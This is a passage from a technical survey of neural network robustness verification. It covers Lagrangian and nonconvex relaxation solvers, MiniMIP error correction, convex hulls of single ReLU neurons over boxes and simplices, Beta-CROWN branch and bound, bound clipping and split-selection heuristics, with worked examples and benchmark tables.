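Lagrangian decomposition, published in 2020, gives each hidden layer two copies of its values, one for the layer before and one for the layer after, and uses Lagrange multipliers to penalise differences between them. Each layer's part of the problem then has a simple solution that a GPU can compute. With suitable step sizes, the method also converges to the optimum of the triangle program, but Xu and colleagues say it typically needs hundreds of iterations per branch. In their tests, it took about as long as α-CROWN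 on the hard problems for the base network (628 seconds against 634) but much longer on the deep network (230 seconds against 82).

A third approach works on the relaxed problem directly. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues, in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, write each neuron's output as

y = (1 − θ)·lower(z) + θ·upper(z),

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the two functions are the lower and upper sides of the relaxation. The input x and the values of θ then determine every other variable. The only constraints left are simple ranges, which projected gradient descent handles easily. Each iteration produces both a feasible point of the relaxed problem and a dual bound, so the distance to the relaxed optimum is never more than the known gap between them.

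The reformulation is not convex, but Bunel and colleagues show that false local minima arise only where the lower and upper functions meet. For example, let s lie between −1 and 1, and minimise a variable v that lies between s² − 1 and 1 − s². The minimum is −1, at s = 0. At s = 1, both limits on v are 0. If θ is above ½, decreasing s from 1 raises v, so gradient descent stops at 0 instead of −1. Resetting θ to 0 leaves v unchanged and lets the search continue.

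They prove that, with a more elaborate version of this reset, the method comes within ε of the relaxed optimum after a number of gradient computations proportional to 1/ε³. The proof requires smooth bounding functions, so it does not cover the ReLU triangle, whose lower side has a corner at zero. The constant in the guarantee can also be very large for deep networks.

The reformulation also requires the lower function to stay below the upper one at every point the search can reach. The slope equality requires the same restriction on the limits. In the two-layer example with exact limits, the reformulated problem has a maximum of 1, while the triangle program gives 0.5.

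In experiments by Bunel and colleagues, methods with the same optimum gave different bounds after a limited number of steps. On a network with 100 hidden ReLUs, a standard solver found an upper bound of 5.64 in 43 seconds (smaller is better). The non-convex method reached 5.68 in 0.09 seconds. The 2018 dual reached only 13.7 in 0.35 seconds, not far below the 17.0 from interval arithmetic. They suggest that the dual's kinks slowed it down.

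FROWN and α-CROWN have no such convergence guarantee, even for smooth relaxations. They have the advantage of starting from the backward bound, which is already a reasonable dual solution.

### Correcting the error afterwards

Optimising the bounding lines cannot tighten the bounds beyond the relaxed optimum. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this limit by measuring some of the error exactly and subtracting it.

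Suppose a linear function U lies above f, and let E = U − f be the error at each input. Then

max f ≤ max U − min E.

Ordinary backward substitution uses only the fact that E is never negative. But the errors of several ReLUs may be zero at different inputs, so their sum can be positive everywhere. In the earlier example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the sum of the two chords exceeds the function by at least 1 at every input. Subtracting 1 lowers the upper bound from 3, the relaxed optimum, to 2, the true maximum.

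The DeepMIP algorithm uses a mixed-integer solver to find the minimum error each time the backward pass crosses a layer. Each problem contains only one layer of ReLUs. Solving it is still NP-hard in general, but the solver can often do so quickly. MiniMIP, a variant that needs less computation, solves only the last problem, in which the bound is a weighted sum of first-layer ReLUs.

The worked example in the paper contains an arithmetic mistake. It reports that DeepMIP lowers a bound from 6.6 to 6, which is the true maximum. One step maximises 2ReLU(x₀ − x₁) + ⅕ReLU(x₂) + 2.4 over inputs between −1 and 1 and gives 6.4, but the correct value is 4 + 0.2 + 2.4 = 6.6. Subtracting the error of 0.4 then leaves a bound of 6.2 rather than 6.

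Zelazny and colleagues tested MiniMIP on 3,829 robustness problems for four fully connected MNIST networks. MiniMIP proved 2,378 of them, compared with 1,087 for their own CPU-only version of α-CROWN and 2,183 for PRIMA, a verifier that relaxes groups of neurons jointly. They built MiniMIP on the same α-CROWN code, so its 1,291 additional proofs over α-CROWN come from the correction. MiniMIP took about 5.6 times as long as α-CROWN and 2.5 times as long as PRIMA.

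## 2021: Exact convex hulls of one neuron over boxes and simplices

MiniMIP keeps the triangle relaxation and reduces its error afterward. Another option is to replace the triangle with a smaller region while still treating one neuron at a time. This is possible even though the triangle is the smallest convex region containing a ReLU's graph, because that graph plots the output against a single number, the summed input z = w·x + b, and many input vectors x give the same z.

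In the running example, the summed input is 0 at both (1, 1) and (½, ½), so the triangle allows an output of ½ at both points. A relaxation that takes the whole vector x into account can rule out this output at (1, 1), but not at (½, ½), because that point is midway between (1, 0), where the ReLU outputs 1, and (0, 1), where it outputs 0.

### The hull over a box

The *convex hull* of a set is the smallest convex region that contains it. Suppose each input to a neuron lies in a known interval, so that x ranges over a box. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives an explicit formula for the convex hull of all pairs (x, y) with y = ReLU(w·x + b). For the ReLU in the running example, it consists of

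y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x₁ − x₂,  y ≤ x₁,  y ≤ 1 − x₂,

with x in the unit square. The lower sides are the same as the triangle's. The chord, y ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂ + 1), is the average of the two new upper inequalities, so it is never tighter than both of them.

The network's output is x₂ + y. Substituting y ≤ 1 − x₂ gives an upper bound of 1, which is the true maximum, whereas the chord gave 1.5. The backward bound on 1.2 minus the output therefore rises from −0.3 to 0.2, the exact minimum, which proves that the output stays below 1.2.

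The upper bound for the earlier two-layer example, ReLU(max(x₁, x₂) − ½), also becomes exact. The new inequality ensures that the second ReLU's input is at most ½, and a backward pass then gives an upper bound of ½, whereas CROWN gave 1.

The box hulls can recover some information about how neurons vary together. For the sum of y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the two chords gave an upper bound of 3. The box hulls include the inequalities y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Each inequality involves only one neuron, but adding them cancels x₂ and gives the true maximum of 2.

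This is consistent with the convex relaxation barrier, which applies to relaxations of the activation function alone. Salman and colleagues' description of the best relaxation also holds for functions with several inputs. Applying it to the neuron as a function of x instead of z gives the box hull.

### Finding the upper inequalities

A ReLU of a linear function is convex, so it is its own best convex lower bound. For the upper bound, we can assume that the weights are positive and the inputs lie between 0 and 1, because rescaling the inputs and reversing those with negative weights reduces every other case to this one.

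To find the highest output the hull allows at a point x, we start at the corner where every coordinate is 0 and switch the coordinates to 1 one at a time, from the largest entry of x to the smallest. This path visits n + 1 corners, and x is a weighted average of them. The highest output is the average of the ReLU's outputs at those corners, with the same weights. A property of the ReLU called supermodularity guarantees that no other way of averaging corners to get x gives a higher output.

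For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) at (0.6, 0.3), the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the point is the weighted average of these corners with weights 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The ReLU outputs 0, 0 and 0.5 at the corners, so the hull's upper bound at the point is 0.15. The chord's upper bound is 0.225, and the true output is 0.

Along any such path, the ReLU outputs 0 until some coordinate h makes the summed input non-negative. If the summed input is r just after that switch, the inequality is

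y ≤ r·x_h + Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where the sum covers the coordinates that switch on after h. Paths with the same h and the same later coordinates give the same inequality, so there are far fewer than n! of them. The number can still be as high as ⌈n/2⌉ times the binomial coefficient "n choose ⌈n/2⌉". That is 1,260 for 10 inputs and about 5 × 10³⁰ for 100.

A solver does not have to list all the inequalities. Given a candidate point, it can sort the coordinates, follow the path to find the tightest inequality at that point, and check whether the point satisfies it. Sorting takes time proportional to n log n, and a weighted-median algorithm reduces this to time proportional to n. Combined with the ellipsoid method, a theoretical algorithm for linear programs, this check allows a program with the box hull at every neuron to be solved in polynomial time when the weights are rational.

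Anderson and colleagues had already described the same region with one extra variable per neuron, in a formulation for mixed-integer solvers. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* removes that variable, which leaves inequalities that backward substitution can use directly. It also proves that the improvement over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. For example, a neuron might have n inputs between 0 and 1, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1. When all inputs are 1, the triangle allows an output of n/4, while the hull allows only 0.

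### A backward pass that changes its upper lines

Backward substitution can use only one upper inequality per neuron, and the best choice depends on the rest of the network. In the running example, choosing y ≤ x₁ would give x₁ + x₂, whose maximum of 2 is worse than the 1.5 obtained with the chord.

The FastC2V algorithm chooses as follows:

1. It runs a backward pass with the lines that CROWN or DeepPoly would use.
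2. It runs a forward pass to construct the point that attains the bound, as in the 2019 proof.
3. At each neuron, it finds the tightest hull inequality at that point. If the point violates the inequality, the inequality replaces the neuron's upper line.
4. It runs the backward pass again and keeps the better of the two bounds.

In the running example, the forward pass reaches x = (1, 1) and y = ½. This point violates y ≤ 1 − x₂, so the algorithm swaps in that inequality and the bound falls to 1. A swap does not always improve the bound, because an inequality that is tighter at one point can be looser elsewhere. Further rounds did not help in the experiments.

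OptC2V needs more computation because it solves the triangle program, adds the most violated hull inequality for each neuron, and solves again, for three rounds. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 test images each method certified and the average time per image. The last column gives the number of correctly classified images whose classification an attack failed to change.

| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | Triangle program | OptC2V | Withstood attack |
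|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks tested, although it uses only two inequalities per neuron. The exception was the large convolutional network, the only one trained to be easy to certify. On five of the seven networks, OptC2V certified more images than kPoly, which relaxes groups of ReLUs jointly. But on the fully connected networks, OptC2V did not certify roughly a third to a half of the images that withstood the attack.

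### Dual solvers for the box hull

OptC2V spends most of its running time on repeated calls to a general-purpose solver. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) replaces the solver with two dual algorithms that run on a GPU. The dual is difficult to solve because it has one multiplier for each of exponentially many inequalities.

Their Active Set algorithm starts from the dual of the triangle program, with the multipliers for all other hull inequalities at zero. After some gradient steps, it finds the most violated hull inequality for each neuron at the current point, adds its multiplier and continues. In the main experiments, it added at most seven multipliers per neuron. Each added multiplier increases memory use.

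Saddle Point avoids this growth by storing only certain sums of the multipliers, which are all the dual value depends on. It can update these sums directly because each step shrinks all but at most one of a neuron's multipliers by the same factor. This requires a cap on each neuron's total multiplier. The bound remains valid, but it cannot reach the optimum if the cap is too low.

On a CIFAR-10 network with pixel changes of up to 5/255, Active Set gave better average bounds than a standard solver using one hull inequality per neuron, in about a twentieth of the time. In a branch-and-bound verifier on the smallest test network, replacing the group's own dual solver for the triangle with Active Set cut the average number of subproblems from 68,582 to 9,472 and the share of problems that timed out from 19% to 7%. Running Active Set for much longer on each subproblem tightened the bounds further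 but increased the average verification time.

De Palma and colleagues also found that the box hull can be looser than the triangle. Anderson and colleagues' formulation uses only the interval of each input to the neuron, whereas the triangle uses limits on the summed input, which may come from an analysis of the whole network. In a small network with two hidden layers, the intervals give an upper limit of 3 on one neuron's summed input, while a linear program over the earlier layers gives 2.25. The network's true minimum output is −1. The triangle program gives a lower bound of −1.2273, and the box hull alone gives −1.2857. Both dual solvers avoid this problem by keeping the triangle's inequalities along with the hull's.

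Even the combination is exact only for one neuron at a time. Consider

|x₁ + x₂ − 1| + |x₁ − x₂|

on the unit square, with each absolute value written as two ReLUs. The expression never exceeds 1. At (½, ½), however, each of the four ReLUs has a box hull that allows an output of ½, so the relaxed maximum is 2. The triangle program gives 2 as well.

### The hull over a simplex

The number of inequalities depends on the shape of the input region. In *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (2021), Harkirat Singh (not the Singh of DeepPoly), Kumar and colleagues derived the convex hull of one neuron over the probability simplex, the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to at most one. This hull needs only one upper inequality, regardless of the number of inputs.

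Simplex inputs arise in at least two verification problems. One is verifying robustness when the absolute changes to all pixels may sum to at most ε. Each pixel's change can be written as ε times the difference between two non-negative variables, one for an increase and one for a decrease, so m pixels give 2m variables that sum to at most one. The other is verifying a text classifier that averages numerical representations of its input words. Each word's share of the text is non-negative and the shares sum to one, so a text of any length corresponds to a point in the simplex.

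Theorem 3.1 covers any convex activation function σ, including the ReLU. For inputs x in the simplex, the convex hull of the pairs (x, σ(w·x + b)) is

**σ(w·x + b) ≤ y ≤ σ(b) + Σᵢ xᵢ[σ(wᵢ + b) − σ(b)].**

The corners of the simplex are the origin and the m points where one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. The right-hand side is the linear function that matches the neuron's output at these corners. Because σ is convex, the neuron's output never exceeds this function on the simplex. Any lower concave function would fall below the output at some corner, so this is the tightest concave upper bound.

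The convex hull over a box needs many inequalities because a point in the box can be a weighted average of the corners in many ways, and different groups of corners determine the hull in different places. In a simplex, each point is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way.

As an example, maximise ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁ over the simplex. The true maximum is 0. The summed input lies between −1 and 1, so the chord gives

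½(x₁ − x₂ + 1) − x₁ = ½ − ½x₁ − ½x₂,

which is ½ at the origin. The ReLU outputs 0 at the origin, 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), so the simplex hull gives y ≤ x₁. Substituting this leaves x₁ − x₁ = 0, the exact answer.

The box hull over the unit square would also give 0 here, since it also includes the constraint y ≤ x₁. The box and simplex hulls differ for ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1.25), a neuron that Singh and colleagues use for comparison. At (½, ½) its true output is 0.25. The simplex hull allows up to 0.375, the triangle 0.5625 and the box hull 0.875. The box hull is the loosest because it must also cover inputs near (1, 1), which lie outside the simplex.

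The simplex hull is never looser than the triangle, and it is tighter when some corner gives a summed input strictly between its lower and upper limits. Singh and colleagues state that their hull is tighter in every dimension, by an amount proportional to the variance of the weights, but their proof does not establish this. They compute the difference between the two relaxations at each corner, and that difference is zero wherever the summed input equals one of these limits. For ReLU(2x₁ − 1) on a two-dimensional simplex, this happens at every corner, so both relaxations give y ≤ x₁ even though the weights, 2 and 0, are not equal.

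### Carrying the simplex through the layers

The theorem applies directly to the first hidden layer. For later layers, Singh and colleagues need a simplex that contains the previous layer's outputs. ReLU outputs are non-negative, so only their sum needs an upper bound. The sum of a layer's outputs is a convex function of its inputs, so its maximum over a simplex occurs at a corner. Evaluating the layer at each corner and taking the largest sum therefore gives a valid upper bound, α_k, for layer k.

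Dividing the layer's weights and biases by α_k makes its outputs sum to at most one. The next layer's weights are multiplied by α_k to cancel this scaling, so the network's final output doesn't change. The simplex hull then applies to the next layer, and the process repeats.

The limit on the first layer's sum is exact, but the simplex it defines can be much larger than the set of outputs the layer can produce. Suppose ten hidden neurons all copy x₁. Their outputs sum to at most 10, so the simplex includes a point where one neuron outputs 10 and the others output 0, although no neuron can exceed 1. An upper line that covers such corners may be looser than the triangle's chord, so the method keeps both bounds.

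### What the recursion solves

Combining these pieces gives a linear program, (5) in Singh and colleagues' paper. For each hidden neuron, it includes both lower sides of the triangle, the chord, and the upper side of the simplex hull. It also requires each hidden layer's outputs to lie in their simplex. The program's size grows linearly with the size of the network.

To avoid a solver, they simplify it to problem (7), which has one lower and one upper line per neuron:

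- A weight a between 0 and 1 combines the two lower sides into y ≥ az, as in α-CROWN.
- A weight ā between 0 and 1 averages the chord and the simplex hull's upper side into one line.
- The input must still lie in the simplex, but the hidden layers no longer have to. Their sums have no limit, and where a is positive their outputs can be negative.

The routine SIMPLEX_BACKWARD then performs ordinary backward substitution with these lines. This gives a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the simplex is the smallest of its values at the m + 1 corners. The full algorithm, Simplex Verify, tunes all the weights by gradient ascent. One evaluation takes about as much computation as two of CROWN's backward passes.

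For fixed weights, the relevant values fall in this order:

**recursion's bound ≤ optimum of (7) ≤ optimum of (5) ≤ exact optimum**

Singh and colleagues write that the recursion returns "the exact optimal value". In context, this is the optimal value of problem (7), so the claim concerns only the leftmost inequality. In Proposition 4.2, they claim only a lower bound for the original problem.

Neither the paper nor its supplement proves the equality; the paper cites an argument by Salman and colleagues instead. As the 2019 proofs showed, that argument leaves open whether the recursion's own dual solution is the best one. The equality also requires that no neuron's lower line be above its upper line at the point that attains the bound, a condition that neither paper states.

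A network with one input and two ReLUs shows that the equality can fail. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

h = ReLU(x − 0.5),  z = ReLU(0.1 − h).

The task is to minimise −z. The exact optimum is −0.1, which the network reaches whenever x is at most 0.5. For both neurons, the chord and the simplex hull give the same upper line, so the choice of ā makes no difference:

h ≤ 0.5x,  z ≤ 0.1 − 0.2h.

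Set both lower weights to 1, so that h ≥ x − 0.5 and z ≥ 0.1 − h. The recursion substitutes

−z ≥ −0.1 + 0.2h ≥ −0.2 + 0.2x

and returns −0.2, at x = 0. To attain this value, h would have to be −0.5. But then the constraints on z would require it to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.2. In problem (7), z can satisfy both of its constraints only if h is non-negative, so the optimum is −0.1. The recursion misses this because it never uses the lower line for z.

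The claim is therefore false as stated. It holds for networks with one hidden layer, because the lines are in the right order everywhere on the input simplex. In deeper networks, it holds whenever the lines do not cross at the constructed point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* makes the same omission when it proves that its backward pass solves its own linear program, because it assumes without proof that the constructed point satisfies every constraint.

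Simplex Verify remains sound despite the error, because the recursion still gives a valid lower bound. Tuning can remove the discrepancy. In the example, gradient ascent would lower the first neuron's weight from 1 to 0, which raises the recursion's bound to −0.1.

The right-hand inequality can be strict even in a network with one input and one hidden layer. Maximise

ReLU(1 − 2x) − ReLU(1 − 3x)

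for x between 0 and 1. The true maximum is ⅓, at x = ⅓. The hull of the first ReLU allows outputs up to 1 − x, and the second ReLU can output 0 at x = ⅓, so problem (5) gives ⅔. Each hull is exact for its own neuron, but the two together are not exact for the difference.

If both ReLUs had positive coefficients, the relaxed maximum would be exact. The upper lines would add up to a linear function that matches the network at every corner of the simplex, and a convex function reaches its maximum over a simplex at a corner. But evaluating the network at each corner would then give the answer without any relaxation.

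### Gains in verified accuracy

Singh and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, limiting the total change across all pixels to 0.35 for MNIST, 0.2 for the largest CIFAR-10 network and 0.5 for the other CIFAR-10 networks. All methods used the same intermediate bounds, so the comparison isolates the effect of the final bound. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method certified.

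| Network | Triangle, tuned slopes | Simplex Verify | Problem (5), standard solver | Withstood attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, wide | 31.0% | 44.6% | 45.2% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, base | 33.6% | 48.0% | 48.6% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 17.9% | 28.8% | 29.4% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 10.8% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10, largest | 60.0% | 66.4% | timed out | 82.3% |

The gain was 13.6 percentage points on MNIST and up to 14.4 on CIFAR-10. Simplex Verify and the tuned triangle method both took about 0.05 seconds per image on a GPU, while the standard solver took 23 to 72 seconds on a CPU to solve problem (5). Simplex Verify certified almost as many images as that solver, so the constraints that problem (7) omits from problem (5) made little difference to these verdicts once the weights were tuned.

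Much of the improvement comes from accounting for each of the neuron's inputs separately, which the box hull also does. Singh and colleagues ran the Active Set solver on the same networks, using the unit cube instead of the input simplex to compute the first layer's upper bounds. It certified 43.0% on MNIST and 45.5% on the base CIFAR-10 network, close to Simplex Verify's results. On the deep network, it certified only 10.9%, hardly better than the triangle. Active Set took 4 to 7 seconds per image, roughly a hundred times as long as Simplex Verify.

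The last experiment used Food-101, a collection of food photographs with recipes. The classifier received the image and the text, and the specification allowed the text to change to anything made from the 1,000 most frequent words. Singh and colleagues kept 10 of the 101 classes and trained three networks, each with a different emphasis on robustness.

| | Most robust network | Second network | Least robust network |
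|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unchanged inputs | 86.3% | 87.3% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy under attack | 84.7% | 84.5% | 19.2% |
| Certified, triangle with tuned slopes | 17.9% | 8.0% | 1.2% |
| Certified, Simplex Verify | 42.2% | 32.8% | 1.3% |

On the first two networks, the simplex hull raised certified accuracy by more than 24 percentage points while still taking 0.08 seconds per example. These networks are more useful for testing the verifier than for deployment, because a network trained on the images alone reached 87.8% accuracy, slightly higher than either of them, and changes to the text cannot affect its predictions.

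## 2021: Complete verification by branching on backward bounds

Even with the simplex hull, many Food-101 inputs that withstood an attack remained uncertified. Branch and bound can settle such cases by splitting unstable neurons, because a ReLU is linear once the sign of its input is known.

### The loop and why it ends

The verifier keeps a list of branches. Each branch consists of the input region X and a set of split constraints, which say that certain neurons have non-negative or non-positive inputs. The list starts with a single branch that has no split constraints, and the verifier repeats four steps:

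1. Take a branch off the list and compute its backward bound, treating every split neuron as linear.
2. If the bound is positive, the property holds throughout the branch, so discard the branch.
3. Otherwise, run the real network at the input x* where the bound's linear function is lowest. If g(x*) is negative, the property is false and x* is a counterexample.
4. If g(x*) is not negative, choose a neuron that is still unstable and add two branches to the list, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0.

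If the list is empty, the property is true, because the two new branches always cover the old one. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes the loop this way.

The loop must end. A split neuron stays split in every later branch, and a branch's limits are never wider than those of the branch it came from, so no new unstable neurons appear. With N unstable neurons at the start, no chain of splits is longer than N. The branches form a binary tree with at most 2ᴺ leaves and 2ᴺ⁺¹ − 1 branches in total. (Later work on *partition complexity* asks how few pieces can suffice.)

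In the running example, max(x₁, x₂) on the unit square, a single split is enough. The output is x₁ in the branch x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₂ in the other. Its upper bound is 1 in both branches, which is the true maximum, whereas the chord gave 1.5. The lower bound on 1.2 minus the output therefore rises from −0.3 to 0.2 in both branches, which proves that the output stays below 1.2.

### When every neuron is fixed and the bound still fails

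The loop can also end without an answer when a branch has no unstable neurons left to split, but its bound is still negative and x* is not a counterexample. This can happen if the recursion uses a split constraint only to choose the ReLU's slope and does not otherwise enforce it.

The function |x₁ − x₂| on the unit square can be written as the network ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). In the branch x₁ ≥ x₂, the network equals x₁ − x₂, which has a minimum of 0 there. But the recursion minimises x₁ − x₂ over the whole square and returns −1, the value at (0, 1), which is in the other branch.

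A multiplier β ≥ 0 puts the constraint back into the bound. Since x₁ − x₂ is non-negative in this branch, subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) cannot raise the function there. This leaves (1 − β)(x₁ − x₂), whose minimum over the square is −|1 − β|. With β = 0 the bound is −1, and with β = 1 it is 0, the exact minimum.

Splitting actually loosened the bound here. Before any split, CROWN's two lower lines add up to (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₁) = 0, which is already exact. A verifier could protect itself by keeping the better of the old and new bounds, but this does not always help. Consider

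g(x) = ReLU(1 − 3x) − ReLU(1 − 2x) + ½

for x between 0 and 1. The exact optimum is 1/6, so the property is true, but the best slope gives a bound of −1/6 before any split. A verifier that splits 1 − 3x first and then 1 − 2x ends with four leaves:

| Sign of 1 − 3x | Sign of 1 − 2x | Inputs in the leaf | g in the leaf | Bound without constraints | Bound with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
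| + | + | 0 to ⅓ | ½ − x | −½ | 1/6 |
| − | + | ⅓ to ½ | 2x − ½ | −½ | 1/6 |
| − | − | ½ to 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| + | − | none | 3/2 − 3x | −3/2 | unlimited |

Without the constraints, three leaves have negative bounds, so the verifier cannot finish the proof. Adding the constraints makes every bound positive. The last leaf is empty, because x cannot be both at most ⅓ and at least ½. The verifier can detect this through the multipliers. Subtracting 2t(1 − 3x) and adding 3t(1 − 2x) raises the function by t at every x, so the bound grows without limit as t increases.

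### Beta-CROWN

*Beta-CROWN* adds these multipliers during backward substitution, after the step through the ReLUs and before the step through the weights. For each split neuron, it subtracts βᵢ from the coefficient on zᵢ if the branch assumes zᵢ ≥ 0, and adds βᵢ if the branch assumes zᵢ ≤ 0. Neither change raises the linear function at any input in the branch, so the bound is valid for every βᵢ ≥ 0. Substitution then continues as usual with the new coefficients. If every multiplier is zero, the result is the ordinary backward bound.

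Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers together with the slopes of the lower lines, as in α-CROWN. The best values give a bound equal to the optimum of the triangle program with the split constraints added, provided the intermediate bounds meet the same condition that α-CROWN requires.

*Beta-CROWN* proves that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete (Theorem 3.3). It is sound because every branch's bound is valid and the branches cover X. For completeness, consider a leaf where every unstable neuron has been split. No triangles remain, so that condition does not matter. The network and the split constraints are all linear in x, so minimising g over the leaf is a linear program, and by duality the best multipliers give its exact optimum. The bound is concave in the multipliers, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes converges to that optimum.

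If the exact optimum is positive, the ascent produces a positive bound after finitely many steps, but if it is zero, the bound may approach zero from below without ever reaching it. The published algorithm stops when its lower and upper bounds are within a chosen tolerance of each other, or when the list of branches reaches a memory limit.

*Fast and Complete*, which introduced α-CROWN, had relied on a linear-programming solver for completeness. Its recursion did not enforce the split constraints, so it called the solver on leaves with no unstable neurons left, where the solver includes the constraints and gives an exact answer. *Beta-CROWN* removes the need for that solver and also uses the constraints in every branch above the leaves, so it can discard a branch that α-CROWN would have to keep splitting.

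### What a tighter bound buys

A verifier that branches is complete if it solves each leaf exactly, even if it uses interval arithmetic everywhere else. Tighter bounds let it discard branches sooner. With 20 unstable neurons, a positive lower bound after five splits removes up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves at once.

Even a slightly tighter bound can greatly reduce the number of branches. Take 20 separate copies of the running example, each with its own pair of inputs, and require the sum of their outputs to stay below 22.2. The true maximum is 20, which leaves a margin of 2.2. Each unsplit neuron adds an error of ½ to the bound, so the verifier can leave at most four neurons unsplit. Every path then needs 16 splits, which gives 65,536 leaves. If a better relaxation halved the error per neuron, eight neurons could stay unsplit and the tree would have 4,096 leaves. The better relaxation would reduce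 the total running time if it took less than about 16 times as long per branch.

A bound that takes r times as long to compute must remove more than 1 − 1/r of the branches to save time. For this reason, *Beta-CROWN* normally computes the intermediate bounds only once, before any split, and afterwards updates only the limits of the split neurons. This makes each branch's bound looser, but the verifier can process many more branches in the same time.

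*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates the intermediate bounds within branches without a new backward pass for each neuron. Its *complete clipping* takes the linear functions that bound a hidden neuron and minimises or maximises them again under the branch's constraints.

With one constraint and a box of inputs, this requires finding a single multiplier, β. The bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of β, with breakpoints where some input's coefficient becomes zero. In the |x₁ − x₂| example, the bound is −|1 − β|, which has its breakpoint at β = 1. Sorting the n breakpoints and checking the slopes between them gives the exact answer in O(n log n) time. With several constraints, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. In a test, this took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while a commercial solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and reached similar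 accuracy.

*Relaxed clipping* requires less computation. It uses a constraint to shrink the input box and then re-evaluates the stored linear functions on the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes about 0.3 seconds per branch, compared with 10 seconds for new backward passes.

The final bound can supply the constraint, since inputs where its linear function is positive need no more checking. In the running example, g is at least 0.7 − ½(x₁ + x₂), so only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.4 remain, and both coordinates must be at least 0.4. On this smaller square, the backward bound is −0.1 instead of −0.3. Its linear function, 0.9 − ½(x₁ + x₂), leaves only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.8, so both coordinates must be at least 0.8. On that square, the bound is 0.1, so clipping the box twice proves the property without any split.

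Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of clipping on networks with few inputs, where splitting the input box is often better than splitting the neurons. The table lists the number of branches and the total time for the properties the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.56 million (150 s) | 1.53 million (169 s) |
| Stability of controllers | 66.4 million (98 s) | 5.3 million (84 s) |
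| Computer systems | 2.30 million (1,166 s) | 2.14 million (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always needed fewer branches, but it was faster on only one benchmark. On the stability problems, it used 96% fewer branches than α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on α-CROWN and *Beta-CROWN*, did without clipping. On the computer systems benchmark, it removed another 7% of the branches but took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping.

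The result can reverse on harder problems. For one controller of a simulated quadrotor, α,β-CROWN timed out after three days, while relaxed clipping took 58 hours and complete clipping took 22. For a larger operating region, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking about 29 hours.

### Choosing which neuron to split

Splitting a poorly chosen neuron may barely improve the bound. Many verifiers choose neurons with BaBSR, which estimates how much each split would improve the bound. Another rule, FSB, tries out promising splits and compares the resulting bounds, which takes longer per branch.

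Li and colleagues instead use the point x* where the bound failed. They score a neuron by multiplying the size of its coefficient by the height of the chord above the ReLU at x*. Suppose neurons A and B have coefficients of equal size. The input of A lies between −2 and 18 and equals 8 at x*, while the input of B lies between −4 and 4 and equals 0 at x*. The chord is 1 above the ReLU at A and 2 above it at B. B is therefore the better choice, although A has the wider interval.

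The score excludes neurons with positive coefficients, which use the lower line. α-CROWN has already tuned that line's slope. Neurons with negative coefficients use the chord, which has no slope to tune, so this verifier can reduce the chord's error only by splitting.

| Network | BaBSR | Li and colleagues | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699 (9.8 s) | 8 (7.1 s) | 6 (10.3 s) |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533 (25.2 s) | 52,884 (30.9 s) | 19,768 (19.6 s) |
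| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474 (40.7 s) | 48,757 (29.4 s) | 34,936 (26.1 s) |
| MNIST | 911 (8.5 s) | 996 (9.6 s) | 651 (8.4 s) |

These are mean branches and time per problem. The new score helped greatly on the deep network but did worse than BaBSR on the wide one. A few very hard problems dominate the means. On the wide network, the median was only 4 branches with the new score and 5 with BaBSR. FSB always produced the smallest trees, but on the deep network its extra work per branch made it the slowest method.

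### When more time does not help

The number of branches a verifier can process grows in proportion to the time limit, but the number it needs can grow exponentially with the number of important neurons. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, measured the effect by running α,β-CROWN with different time limits per image on networks that had not been trained to be easy to verify and on one that had.

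| Network | Certified, 10 s limit | Certified, 2,000 s limit | Highest possible, given attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 33% | 40% | 90% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 100 | 23% | 28% | 86% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 41% | 44% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 34% | 42% | 62% |
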